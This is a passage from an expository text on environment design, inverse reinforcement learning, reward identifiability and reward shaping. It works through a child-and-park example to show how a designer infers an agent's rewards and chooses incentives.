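In the outcome where agent 1 chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, neither agent can gain by deviating, so the designer has to give out 0 added reward. If the designer wanted both agents to use the fast provider, each could gain 1 by switching to the slow one, so the designer would have to give out 2 in total. An outcome from which no agent can gain by deviating alone is a Nash equilibrium, so the designer can implement an outcome without giving out any added reward exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. In the child's case there is only one agent, so the sum has one term, the 1.35 − 0.81 = 0.54 that the child could gain by going to the park.

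With free implementation, the designer can therefore only steer the agents towards an equilibrium they might otherwise have missed. To hold them anywhere else, it must compensate each agent for what it gives up by staying there.

As in an MDP, the problem becomes hard when the designer accepts any outcome from a set. Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed to prove this, but Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, report that later researchers found an error in the proof. Chen and colleagues give their own proof and show that the problem is NP-hard even with two agents and a budget of zero. The main difficulty is deciding which acceptable strategy should dominate each unwanted one. Monderer and Tennenholtz also proposed an efficient algorithm for a stricter version, in which every acceptable outcome must remain possible. Other researchers showed that the algorithm sometimes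 misses the cheapest solution, and Chen and colleagues proved that this version is NP-hard too.

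## Inferring the agent's reward from its behaviour

The methods for computing incentives require the agent's own reward, which the designer rarely knows. For example, parents can see that their child goes to the park after school, but they have to infer from this what the child likes and how much.

In an MDP, finding the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's costs from its optimal behaviour. Economists took it up in the 1970s. They wanted to know people's rewards as well as their past behaviour, because people act differently when a government changes its policy, and a forecaster who knows what they want can predict how. A designer has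 the same reason to infer an agent's reward, since it is about to change the agent's situation.

### The condition for a policy to be optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. These are the reward functions under which no single departure from the policy increases the agent's expected total reward.

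Write R and V as columns of numbers, with one entry for each state. Let P_π be the table whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state when the agent follows π. Let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The equation for the value function then becomes

V = R + γ · P_π · V

and solving it for V gives

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Its entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state, the same weights (1, 0.9 and 0.81) that gave the value of the walk home.

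As in the linear program for the cheapest incentives, the current reward cancels, and a departure to action a doesn't pay if P_π · V ≥ P_a · V in every state. Substituting the solution for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

The designer knows everything here except R, and the condition is linear in R. Each state contributes one inequality for every action the agent could have taken instead, so an MDP with 20 states and 5 actions gives 80 inequalities.

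For the child's one choice, at the school gate, put the states in the order school, park, road, home. The school's row of P_π − P_a is then (0, 1, −1, 0). The value of the park is R(park), and the value of the road is R(road) + 0.9 · R(home). The condition is therefore

R(park) − R(road) − 0.9 · R(home) ≥ 0

and this is all that an optimal child's visits to the park reveal about its rewards.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

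The condition holds for a region of reward functions. R = 0 always satisfies it, because every policy then earns the same reward. If R satisfies it, so does every positive multiple of R. Requiring that the child strictly prefer the park would exclude R = 0, but not a reward function a thousand times smaller than the true one.

All the reward functions below are consistent with the child going to the park. The last column gives the payment on the road that would leave the child indifferent, so the parents must pay slightly more than that.

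| R(park) | R(road) | R(home) | Payment on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payment equals the left-hand side of the inequality. When the parents see their child go to the park, they learn only that this number isn't negative, so they would not have to pay the child to go there. Zhang and Parkes limit the size of the agent's rewards, which makes the region finite but can leave it large. If every reward lies between −2 and 2, the payment could be anything from 0 to 5.8.

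Ng and Russell use two rules of thumb to choose one reward function from the region, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. They look for rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and subtract a penalty for the total size of the rewards. With rewards between −2 and 2 and no penalty, this method gives the child 2 for the park and −2 for both the road and home, which implies a payment of 5.8. A penalty of 0.85 per unit of reward changes home to 0 and the payment to 4. A penalty of 1 makes every reward 0, so the parents would expect any payment, however small, to work. The true payment is 0.6. The parents need their child's actual reward function to set the payment correctly, but the rules only produce a simple one that fits the behaviour.

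### Why the designer needs the size of the reward

Imitating an agent does not require knowing its true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) show that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. A robot that copies the child would go to the park whether its programmer gave it the rewards (1.5, 0, 1) or (15, 0, 10).

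The programmer can replace the robot's reward altogether, but the parents can only add to the child's existing rewards. In Zhang and Parkes's example, a seller who has learned only the relative sizes of a car buyer's rewards might offer a discount of five dollars, which won't change the buyer's mind.

In environment design, when parents offer a child snacks as an incentive, the snack sets the unit of reward, and the parents need to know how many snacks an afternoon in the park is worth to the child. Without an incentive for comparison, saying that the child's rewards are ten times larger would mean nothing, because the unit of utility is arbitrary in standard utility theory.

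Watching an optimal planner in more environments cannot reveal the scale of its reward, because R and 10 · R lead to the same choices in every environment. Cao and colleagues report earlier work by Amin, Singh and others, who showed that an observer can identify a reward on states, up to its scale and an added constant, by watching the agent in several well-chosen environments. To find the scale, the designer can offer trial incentives of known size or rely on a known pattern in the agent's mistakes.

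### Additions that change nothing

Some differences between reward functions don't matter to the designer. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the state in which the day is over, and add

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP. They also prove a converse: any other addition can make the agent's new optimal policy a bad one by the original reward, unless one knows more about the MDP. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless.) Additions of this form are called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential.

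The proof rests on a sum that cancels. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γ · Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ · (γ · Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the potentials along a route cancel except the one at the start, so every route from a given state gains or loses the same amount. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that each policy remains as far from the optimum as it was, so an agent that was nearly optimal before the addition is still nearly optimal after it.

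Shaping works like a loan on terms the agent considers fair. Suppose the parents give the child a reward of 1.8 as it leaves the road for home, then take back 2 when the day ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the net value from the road is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the child has no new reason to walk home. A designer therefore cannot redirect an optimal planner with shaping, however large the rewards. Programmers instead use shaping to guide learning systems that have not yet found the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to additions that were not potential-based. Parents can make a similar mistake if they reward every step towards home but don't penalise steps away from it, because the child may then walk up and down the road all afternoon.

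The theorem also means that a designer that only adds rewards doesn't need to know whether the agent's reward contains shaping. A designer that believes the reward is R + F when it is really R expects the agent to plan with R + F + Δ. This is R + Δ with shaping added, so the designer predicts the agent's behaviour correctly for every Δ.

For example, let Φ be 0 at school, 1 at the park and on the road, and 2 at home. Shaping turns the child's original rewards into 0.9 at school, 0.5 at the park, 0.8 on the road and −1 at home. The original child likes being at home and has no feelings about the walk, while a child with the shaped rewards enjoys the walk and dislikes being at home. Yet both value the park route at 1.35 and the walk home at 0.81, and both would need an added reward of just over 0.6 on the road to choose the walk home. The parents therefore lose nothing by mistaking one child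 for the other, as long as they only add rewards.

### When the transition probabilities change

Confusing these two children becomes a problem if the parents change the map. Locking the park gate on half of all afternoons is enough to send the original child home. But if the parents believe the child has the shaped rewards, they calculate a value of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 for the park and 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.09 for the walk home, leaving out the 0.9 at school, which the child collects in any case. They conclude that locking the gate this often wouldn't keep the child away from the park, and may drop a plan that would have worked.

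This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers every MDP, because the theorem is about additions to moves between states, and the parents attached them to the states themselves. The 0.9 at school was the addition for moving to the park or the road, both of which have a potential of 1. A child who finds the gate locked makes neither move, so shouldn't receive it. If the parents had recorded the additions move by move, they would have computed 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.45) = 0.675 for the park and 0.81 for home, and predicted correctly.

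Recording rewards by move introduces another ambiguity, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose the road ends at home or at a grandmother's house with equal probability. A child who gets 2 for arriving home and 0 for arriving at the grandmother's makes the same choices as a child with those rewards swapped, because arriving is worth 1 on average to both. If the parents then make the road always lead home, arriving is worth 2 to the first child and 0 to the second.

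Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity has no limit. For any expected rewards assigned to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities change, some reward function produces those values in the new environment and still fits everything observed in the old one. Even an observer who knew the agent's whole Q function could not rule it out. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, so a designer can avoid it by assuming that they don't. The problem with shaping would remain, as the locked gate shows.

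### What noisy choices reveal

An agent that never errs reveals only which option it prefers. An agent that sometimes errs can also reveal by how much, if its errors become rarer as the stakes rise. The standard model of such an agent is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q is the optimal Q function. A large β means few errors. For the child at the school gate,

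log(probability of park / probability of road) = β · (Q(school, park) − Q(school, road))

With the original rewards, the difference in Q is 0.54, and a child with β = 2 goes home on about 25% of afternoons. Parents who know β can recover this difference without offering any payment, by dividing the logarithm of the odds against going home, 1.08, by 2. The result, 0.54, is the present value of the payment that would make the two routes equally attractive. If all the rewards were ten times larger, a child with the same β would go home about once in 49,000 afternoons, so the parents could easily tell the two cases apart.

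The parents could not infer the size of the child's rewards without knowing β, because they learn only the product of β and the reward. A child with ten times the rewards and β = 0.2 goes home exactly as often as the original child. Even if the parents know β, they may learn little when errors are rare. With β = 10, the child goes home on about 0.45% of afternoons, and there is a 42% chance that it never does so in a school year of 190 days.

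Cao and colleagues work out everything that behaviour reveals about a closely related agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. The bonus has a known weight λ, which plays the role of 1/β. For any function v on the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′)

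Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The behaviour determines the first term, and the other two are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next states. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies 80 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the remaining 20 are the values of v.

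Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines its reward up to shaping and the redistribution of rewards among possible next states. Neither change matters to a designer who only adds rewards. An optimal planner's policy leaves much more ambiguity, because the reward can also be rescaled or changed in any other way that keeps the same actions optimal. In the table above, the rewards (1.5, 0, 1) and (1.5, 0, 0) are not related by shaping, and they require different payments.

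Noise in the agent's choices also helps an observer who sees only its movements. An optimal agent may never enter large parts of its environment, so the observer learns only that the rewards there are not attractive enough to draw it in. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily and eventually tries everything it can reach, so its movements give the observer more evidence about those rewards.

This depends on the kind of noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other patterns of error do not reveal the size of the rewards. Suppose that on a quarter of afternoons a child forgets where it was going and ends up at home, however much it likes the park. Its record looks just like that of the child with β = 2, but does not show how large its rewards are.

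### A second environment

The remaining ambiguity arises because a choice reflects both immediate rewards and the value of what comes later, and an observer who sees one agent in one environment cannot separate them. Cao and colleagues also show that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant by watching two noisy agents with the same reward, if the agents have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. In an MDP that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices.

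Suppose the child has a younger sibling with the same tastes but less patience, with γ = 0.5. From the older child's choices, the parents work out that

R(park) − R(road) − 0.9 · R(home) = 0.6

and from the younger child's that

R(park) − R(road) − 0.5 · R(home) = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4 · R(home) = 0.4, so home is worth 1 and the park is worth 1.5 more than the road. The children have too few choices for the parents to work out the park's and the road's individual values, so the full theorem doesn't apply to this map.

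The calculation is sensitive to error if the two situations are similar. Had the younger child's γ been 0.88, the parents would have divided by 0.02 instead of 0.4, and an error of 0.01 in either equation would have shifted their estimate of home by 0.5. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in the estimated policies can grow large when the two environments give nearly the same equations.

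A deadline can serve as the second environment. An agent with little time left has less future to consider, so its late choices resemble those of a less patient agent. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can also determine the reward up to a constant. This requires that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows what the agent gets at the end. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths. In one of their examples, which has three states, a horizon of seven periods is enough.

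### Preferences and irrationality

To infer a reward, the designer needs a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the designer cannot get this model from behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy, and pointed out that many different pairs produce the same policy.

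The child who goes to the park may like it and plan well, may prefer to be at home but reliably choose the worst option by its own standards, or may want nothing and go out of habit. If the parents only watch, they can never tell which explanation is right, because all three fit the child's behaviour equally well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, because a planner that always does its worst takes hardly any longer to describe than one that always does its best. A realistic account of a person, including their biases, would be more complicated than either.

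A designer can change the agent's rewards as well as watch its behaviour. If the parents leave a snack worth 1 on the road, the child who plans well goes home. The child who picks the worst option has even more reason to avoid the road, and the parents would have to leave the snack at the park to get that child to go home. The child with the habit ignores snacks. The parents could tell the three apart after a few trials, provided that each child treats a snack like its other rewards.

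This reply is limited because some explanations predict the same behaviour under every possible incentive. Suppose one child gets a reward of 1.5 from the park, while another gets nothing from it but always overestimates its reward by 1.5 when planning. Both respond identically to any snack offered as an incentive. The difference doesn't matter to parents who only want the child home, since the same snack works in either case. It does matter if they also care about the child's welfare, because only the first child loses an afternoon it would have enjoyed. The argument is therefore a much smaller problem for a designer who wants to predict and steer behaviour than for one who wants to do what is good for the agent.

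Another reply is to study how the agent plans in situations where nobody doubts what it wants. If a child joins the longer of two queues for the same ice cream, it has probably misjudged the queues, and its parents can allow for similar mistakes elsewhere. But the parents are assuming that the child wants its ice cream sooner, which they didn't learn from its choice of queue. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that an observer must assume something about what the agent wants or how it plans. Zhang and Parkes assume that the agent plans optimally.

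### When the model of the agent is wrong

Any simple assumption of this kind will be partly false for people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how human preferences relate to behaviour. How much the error matters depends on which part of the model is wrong and how the designer uses the inferred reward.

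Suppose the child has β = 2, but the parents believe that β is 1. They estimate the difference between the routes at 1.08 instead of 0.54, so they pay twice the amount that would make the two equally attractive. The child then goes home on about 75% of afternoons, which is more than the parents planned for. If the parents instead believe that β is 4, they pay 0.27, and the child goes home on only 37% of afternoons.

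An agent's mistaken beliefs can also mislead the designer. In the earlier example, the child is certain that the road leads home, but on half of afternoons a friend's family takes the child in and the day ends there. The parents know the true odds and wrongly assume that the child does too. Suppose they also know that the park is worth 1.5 and the road 0. To explain how often the child chooses the road, they have to conclude that home is worth 2, twice its real value. They then calculate that making the routes equally attractive requires a snack at home worth about 1.33, though 0.67 would be enough.

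In all these cases, the parents' model fits every afternoon they have observed, and it would predict next week's equally well if nothing changed. They discover their error only when they put out a snack and the child responds more or less than they expected.

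## Learning the agent's reward by offering incentives

A designer can learn about an agent's reward function by deliberately testing incentives that may fail. In active indirect elicitation, which Zhang and Parkes proposed in 2008, the designer offers the incentive that would work if its current guess about the agent's reward function were right. If the incentive fails, the designer rules out that guess and every other reward function inconsistent with the failure. The method is active because the designer produces new evidence, and indirect because the designer never asks the agent anything.

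### Guess, offer, observe

In the workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes consider a designer that wants one target policy and knows everything about the agent except its reward. The designer keeps a list of inequalities that the agent's reward must satisfy, starting with those implied by the agent's behaviour without incentives. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Guess a reward function R̂ that satisfies the whole list and for which some admissible incentive function Δ̂ would produce the target policy with a margin of ε.
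2. Offer Δ̂ to the agent.
3. Observe the policy π′ that the agent adopts.
4. If π′ is the target policy, stop and keep the incentives.
5. Otherwise, add the inequalities that make π′ optimal under R + Δ̂, and go back to step 1.

The new inequalities are the IRL condition with the incentive included:

(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)⁻¹(R + Δ̂) ≥ 0, for every action a

The designer chose Δ̂, so R is still the only unknown and the inequalities are still linear. They always exclude the failed guess R̂, because an agent with that reward would have followed the target policy. They can also limit the scale of the agent's reward, since the size of Δ̂ is known.

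The designer gives up if step 1 yields no guess, because no admissible incentive function can then produce the target policy with the required margin, whichever of the remaining reward functions is the true one.

### Finding the child's price

Suppose the parents want their child to walk home and will pay only on the road. They need to know what payment would leave the child indifferent between the park and the walk home. The true value is 0.6, but the parents know only that it lies between 0 and 2. They guess 0.99, add a margin of 0.01 and offer 1. The child goes home, and the method stops after one round.

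The parents still don't know how much their child values the park, the road or home, or whether the threshold is 0.1 or 0.9, but a payment of 1 works in either case. When the agent's reward is unknown, Zhang and Parkes drop the requirement that the incentives be as small as possible and accept any admissible incentives that produce the target policy.

Parents who want to pay less can keep going and halve the range each time:

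| Offer on the road | The child goes | The threshold is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | to the park | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | home | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | home | 0.5 and 0.625 |

An offer of 0.625 has a present value of about 0.56 at the school gate, compared with 0.9 for the original offer and a minimum of 0.54. It saves the parents about 0.34 per afternoon, but the child spent one afternoon in the park while they searched for it. Suppose the parents gain 3 when the child gets home and lose 1 when it is in the park, the midpoints of the ranges in Zhang and Parkes's simulation. The failed offer of 0.5 then leaves them 2.43 worse off than another offer of 1 would have. They recover this on the seventh afternoon at 0.625, so the extra search is worthwhile in September but not in the last week of the school year.

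The designer can also give up without learning the agent's reward. With a budget of 0.5, the parents can pay at most about 0.556 on the road. If they offer 0.555 and the child goes to the park, they have no affordable payment left to try. The threshold could be 0.6 or 1.9, and the parents have no reason to find out which.

Zhang and Parkes find direct questions intrusive. They also point out that an answer usually adds a single constraint on the agent's reward, whereas an observed policy adds one for every alternative action in every state. But a trial took the parents an afternoon, which a question wouldn't have, and an agent may find a series of changing offers intrusive too.

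### How many rounds it can take

If only one number is unknown, an obvious strategy is to repeatedly halve the range of values it could take. But an agent in an MDP has an unknown reward in every state, so the designer is searching a region with |S| dimensions, one for each state.

Zhang and Parkes first show that the search ends however the designer chooses its guesses. The proof uses the margin ε. If every reward changes by less than

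δ = ε(1 − γ) / (2γ)

then the value of each state changes by less than δ / (1 − γ), and the difference between two Q values changes by less than 2γδ / (1 − γ) = ε. So if the target policy leads by ε in Q values under the guessed reward, it remains optimal under every reward function within δ of the guess. When the offer fails, the designer can discard all of these reward functions together. They fill a cube around the guess, and only finitely many such cubes are needed to cover the region.

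The number of cubes can be enormous. If no reward is larger than Rmax in absolute value, Zhang and Parkes give the number as (Rmax / δ)^|S|. For 100 states, γ = 0.7, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, δ is about 0.0021 and the number of cubes is about 10^267.

The designer can do much better by always guessing the centroid, the average of all the reward functions still in play. These form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. When an offer fails, the reward functions that survive form a smaller convex region without the centroid, so a flat cut through the centroid can leave all of them on one side. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum from 1960, each side of such a cut contains at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%. Every failure therefore removes at least 37% of what was left, and the number of rounds is at most

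|S| · log_b(Rmax / δ), where b = 1 / (1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58

With the same numbers as before, this is about 13.4 rounds per state, or 1,340 rounds for 100 states. The total now grows only in proportion to the number of states. But at one round per afternoon, it would still take seven school years, and a child's tastes would change in that time.

Computing the exact centroid is intractable, so Zhang and Parkes average a sample of random points from the region instead. Using this average still removes a constant fraction of the volume, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The number of operations per guess grows with the sixth power of the number of states, reaching about a trillion for 100 states. They doubt this would scale well.

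For practical use, they recommend a heuristic that solves one linear program per round. It looks for a guess and an incentive function that satisfy all the inequalities, including those for the target policy, with as much slack as possible. The slack keeps the guess away from the edge of the region. It also makes the predicted response robust, so that a failed offer rules out a large volume around the guess as well as the guess itself. As in Ng and Russell's method for choosing among rewards, a penalty discourages needlessly large rewards.

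Zhang and Parkes tested the heuristic in a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange the links on a website in a particular way. The heuristic needed about 10 rounds on average for MDPs with up to 100 states. This result is only loosely comparable with the bound of 1,340 above, because they report it in a footnote without the discount factor, the margin or the number of runs. The bound also covers the worst possible agent and a designer who guesses centroids, while the 10 rounds are an average for a different way of guessing. The heuristic itself is guaranteed only to finish eventually. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that worst cases are rare, at least among simulated agents who plan perfectly.

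In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to designers who observe only part of the agent's behaviour or have a target for only some of the states.

### When the designer doesn't know what to aim for

When the designer has its own reward function G, an offer that works as predicted may still not be the best one. On the four-by-four grid, for example, the parents might guess that a small snack will persuade their child to come home after visiting the park. If the child does, the parents learn very little about whether any incentive they could offer would get the child to walk directly home.

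In their other 2008 paper, Zhang and Parkes have the designer keep track of the best result so far. The designer guesses only reward functions for which some admissible incentive would improve on that result by at least a small amount κ. In each round, the agent's response either contradicts the guess or improves the best result by at least κ, and each of these can happen only finitely many times. When no guess is left, the best incentives found are within κ of the best that the budget allows with a margin of ε.

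The experiments used the example of the child walking home, on maps with up to 16 states, with γ = 0.7 and ε = κ = 0.01. They used randomly drawn rewards, averaged every result over 10 instances, and stopped any search that reached 50 rounds. A version of the slack heuristic did best, averaging under 7 rounds at every map size. On the larger maps, all four heuristics averaged under 15 rounds. The weakest heuristic always chose the reward guess that would be best for the parents if correct. It did badly on small maps because its optimistic offers failed without ruling out many other possible rewards.

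These counts include the rounds needed to confirm that nothing better exists, so the parents had often found good incentives earlier. But ten instances is a small sample, and the cap of 50 rounds makes a slow heuristic look better than it is. The simulated child was also a perfect planner who adjusted at once. A real child might need a week or more to settle into each new arrangement, so seven rounds could take up much of a term. Each round also requires solving a mixed integer program, and programs of this kind took minutes to solve with 20 states.

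For general goals, Zhang and colleagues search over the value of the result instead. The designer picks a value halfway between the worst and best conceivable, then makes guesses and offers as before to try to achieve at least that value. It aims higher if it succeeds and lower if no remaining guess about the agent would allow that value.

The four offers in the table illustrate this search. Suppose a walk home is worth 2 to the parents, minus whatever they pay on the road, and an afternoon in the park is worth 0. The value of the walk is measured when the child is on the road. The parents first aim for a value of 1, which lets them pay up to 1, and succeed. They then aim for 1.5, which lets them pay up to 0.5, and fail. Their next two targets, 1.25 and 1.375, both succeed. The best possible value is just under 1.4, and the parents know from the failed attempt that it is no higher than 1.5.

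If the designer has a finite list of possible agents, the number of rounds is at most the number of agents on the list plus the number of halvings needed to reduce the range of values to κ. With ten possible agents, a range of 2 and κ = 0.125, the limit is 10 + 4 = 14 rounds.

For a continuous range of agents, Zhang and colleagues prove a fast bound like the one for a single target policy, but only if the agents still under consideration always form a convex region. A single target policy satisfies this condition. When several policies would be good enough, each has its own convex region of reward functions for which the designer could induce it. The union of these regions may not be convex, and its centroid could even lie outside it. The 2008 search for the best attainable policy has this problem, so it has only the slow guarantee.

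The fast bound also comes with a weaker guarantee. A cut just beyond a failed guess might remove some of the reward functions close to the true one, so Zhang and colleagues move each cut back until it almost touches the guess. This keeps those reward functions, but the designer can be sure only of the results that it could induce with twice the usual margin.

### Learning the whole reward

Designers who stop early know little about the agent, which is a problem if they later encounter it in another situation. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to identify the entire reward. Their observer wants to act on a person's behalf in many tasks. In one of their examples, programmers can easily reward a self-driving car for parking but find it hard to describe the courtesy people expect of a driver. The person's total reward in a task is a fixed personal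 reward plus a known reward for the task. This sum has the same form as R + Δ.

If the observer can choose both the environment and the task rewards, it can run a separate binary search for every state at the same time. For example, suppose every room in a house opens onto one hallway, and the child can either stay in its room or leave for the hallway and remain there. The observer sets the value of the hallway to 0 and adds a known extra reward to each room. If the child stays in the kitchen, its own reward for the kitchen plus the extra is at least 0, and if it leaves, the sum is at most 0. The observer then adjusts all the extras and repeats the experiment.

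If the child's rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each of them to within 0.01, however many rooms there are. As in Zhang and Parkes's bound, one demonstration shows what the agent does everywhere, so with 100 rooms, each demonstration means watching the child start from all 100. Seven is still far fewer than 1,340. The hallway lets the observer test each room separately, which an ordinary map doesn't, and no budget limits the extra rewards. The observer also needs negative extra rewards for the rooms that the child likes. It could avoid these by adding 1 to the extra reward in every room and in the hallway, which would not change the child's choices, but it would then be giving the child extra reward almost everywhere.

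The rewards that remain possible after such a search differ only by a constant. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same choices in every task only if they differ by a constant, so the observer has learned everything about the reward that could affect behaviour.

A policy-teaching designer usually has to work with the environment as it is. Amin and colleagues show that the designer can then identify the reward only if the agent's possible policies differ enough in how often they visit each state. The policies on the child's simple map don't differ enough. Consider two children who both get 1.5 at the park. The first gets 0 on the road and 1 at home, the second gets 0.9 on the road and 0 at home, and both have a threshold of 0.6. They respond identically to every incentive the parents could offer on this map, so the parents cannot tell them apart and do not need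 to. If the town opened a footpath straight from the school to home, a snack worth 0.6 at home would bring the first child home by the footpath, while the second would still go to the park. The second child would need a snack worth more than 2/3, and would then come home by the road.

Amin and colleagues also consider an observer who cannot choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one whenever the proposal is worse than the best by more than ε. The observer keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around all the rewards still possible and treats its centre as the true reward. After each mistake, it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and draws a smaller one around the remaining half. With d unknown rewards, it makes at most 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε) mistakes, where the logarithm is natural. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 168,000. An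 ellipsoid is much easier to compute with than a centroid, but for d = 100 each mistake is guaranteed to reduce the volume by only about 0.5%. Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε), so being able to choose the tasks makes a real difference.

### Agents that sometimes err

All these methods permanently discard reward functions, which is risky if the agent makes mistakes. When offered 1 on the road, the noisy child from before, with β = 2, values the walk home at 1.71 and the park at 1.35, but still goes to the park on about a third of afternoons. If the parents make their offer on one of those afternoons, they conclude that the threshold is at least 1 and discard the child's true reward function. After a few such errors, the list of inequalities may have no solution, and the parents would give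 up even though they could easily have persuaded the child.

This cannot happen in the strict theory, because the designer observes the policy of an agent that never errs. Zhang and Parkes suggest a Bayesian version as future work, in which the designer assigns probabilities to the possible rewards. If the parents think that thresholds of 0.6 and 1.4 are equally likely and know that β is 2, a refused offer of 1 lowers the probability of 0.6 from 50% to about 33%, though responses on later afternoons can raise it again.

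*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) takes this Bayesian approach but changes the map instead of the rewards. In each round, the observer picks an environment, watches a person act in it and updates its probabilities. Here the purpose of environment design is to learn the person's reward rather than to change what the person does. Zhang and Parkes had already noted that a designer can learn from responses to changed transitions in much the same way as from responses to incentives, as long as the set of states stays the same.

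To choose an environment, the observer asks how much it would lose there by acting on its present beliefs. For a transition function T and a policy π, the expected loss, or Bayesian regret, is

BR(T, π) = the average over possible rewards R of (V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T))

V*(R, T) is the most that anyone could get in the environment under R, and V(π, R, T) is what π would get. The observer finds the policy with the lowest regret for every available environment, and then picks the environment where even this lowest regret is highest:

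maximise over T the minimum over π of BR(T, π)

Suppose the parents cannot tell which of the two children with a threshold of 0.6 is theirs, and consider both equally likely. On the usual map, going to the park is best for either child, so the regret is 0 and the parents would learn nothing by watching. Opening the footpath doesn't help, because both children would still prefer the park. If the park is shut instead, and the child can either take the footpath home or play on the road until the day ends, the children's preferences differ. Home is worth 0.9 to the first child and 0 to the second, while the road is worth 0 to the first and 0.81 to the second. If the parents had to choose for the child, they would do best to choose home, with an average loss of 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. They should therefore use this map, and if the child rarely errs, they can tell which child they have after one afternoon.

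A simpler rule is to choose the environment that most reduces uncertainty about the rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that this can waste demonstrations on states that no sensible policy would visit in any of the environments. Such states add nothing to the regret under their rule. They also prove that once the highest regret reaches 0, the observer can act optimally in every environment in the set by treating its average reward function as the true one.

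They illustrate the method with a maze that contains lava and three goal squares. The person always walks to the nearest goal, so an observer who watches the same maze repeatedly would never find the other two. The observer located all three goals and most of the lava by choosing three mazes in turn. They report that in further tests, including some with simulated robots, choosing the environments produced more accurate reward estimates from fewer demonstrations, and that these estimates were more robust to changes in the environment. A designer who can rearrange the surroundings cheaply may therefore benefit from learning from a few test maps before paying for any incentives.

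### Learning while paying

Counting rounds gives every offer equal weight, although the parents lost far more on their failed offer of 0.5 than on their successful ones. Economists call the problem of a principal who doesn't know an agent's preferences adverse selection, and some recent work on this problem measures the principal's total gain while it learns.

*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) considers a principal who sees the agent's past actions but never its rewards. Economists had mostly studied hidden preferences in one-shot games, or in repeated games with restrictive assumptions. The paper describes learning these preferences over time as an unexplored problem, although Zhang and Parkes had studied a version of it in 2008, for an agent in an MDP and without counting the cost of failed offers.

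The agent in that work knows its own rewards. In *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023), both parties receive random rewards, neither knows the averages, and each tries to maximise its own total. The principal therefore has to learn about an agent whose estimates are changing. Suppose a new park opens and the child has been there twice, both times in good weather. The child refuses an offer of 0.5 to come home, but would accept it after a few wet afternoons. If the parents had ruled out 0.5 after the first refusal, they would keep offering more than necessary.

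A designer may also offer an incentive only to learn the agent's reward. Parents who suspected that their child was one of two types, one with a threshold of 0.6 and the other 1.4, could find out which with a single offer between the thresholds, such as 1, provided the child planned optimally and didn't refuse in the hope of a better offer.

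## Agents that anticipate, learn from or resist incentives

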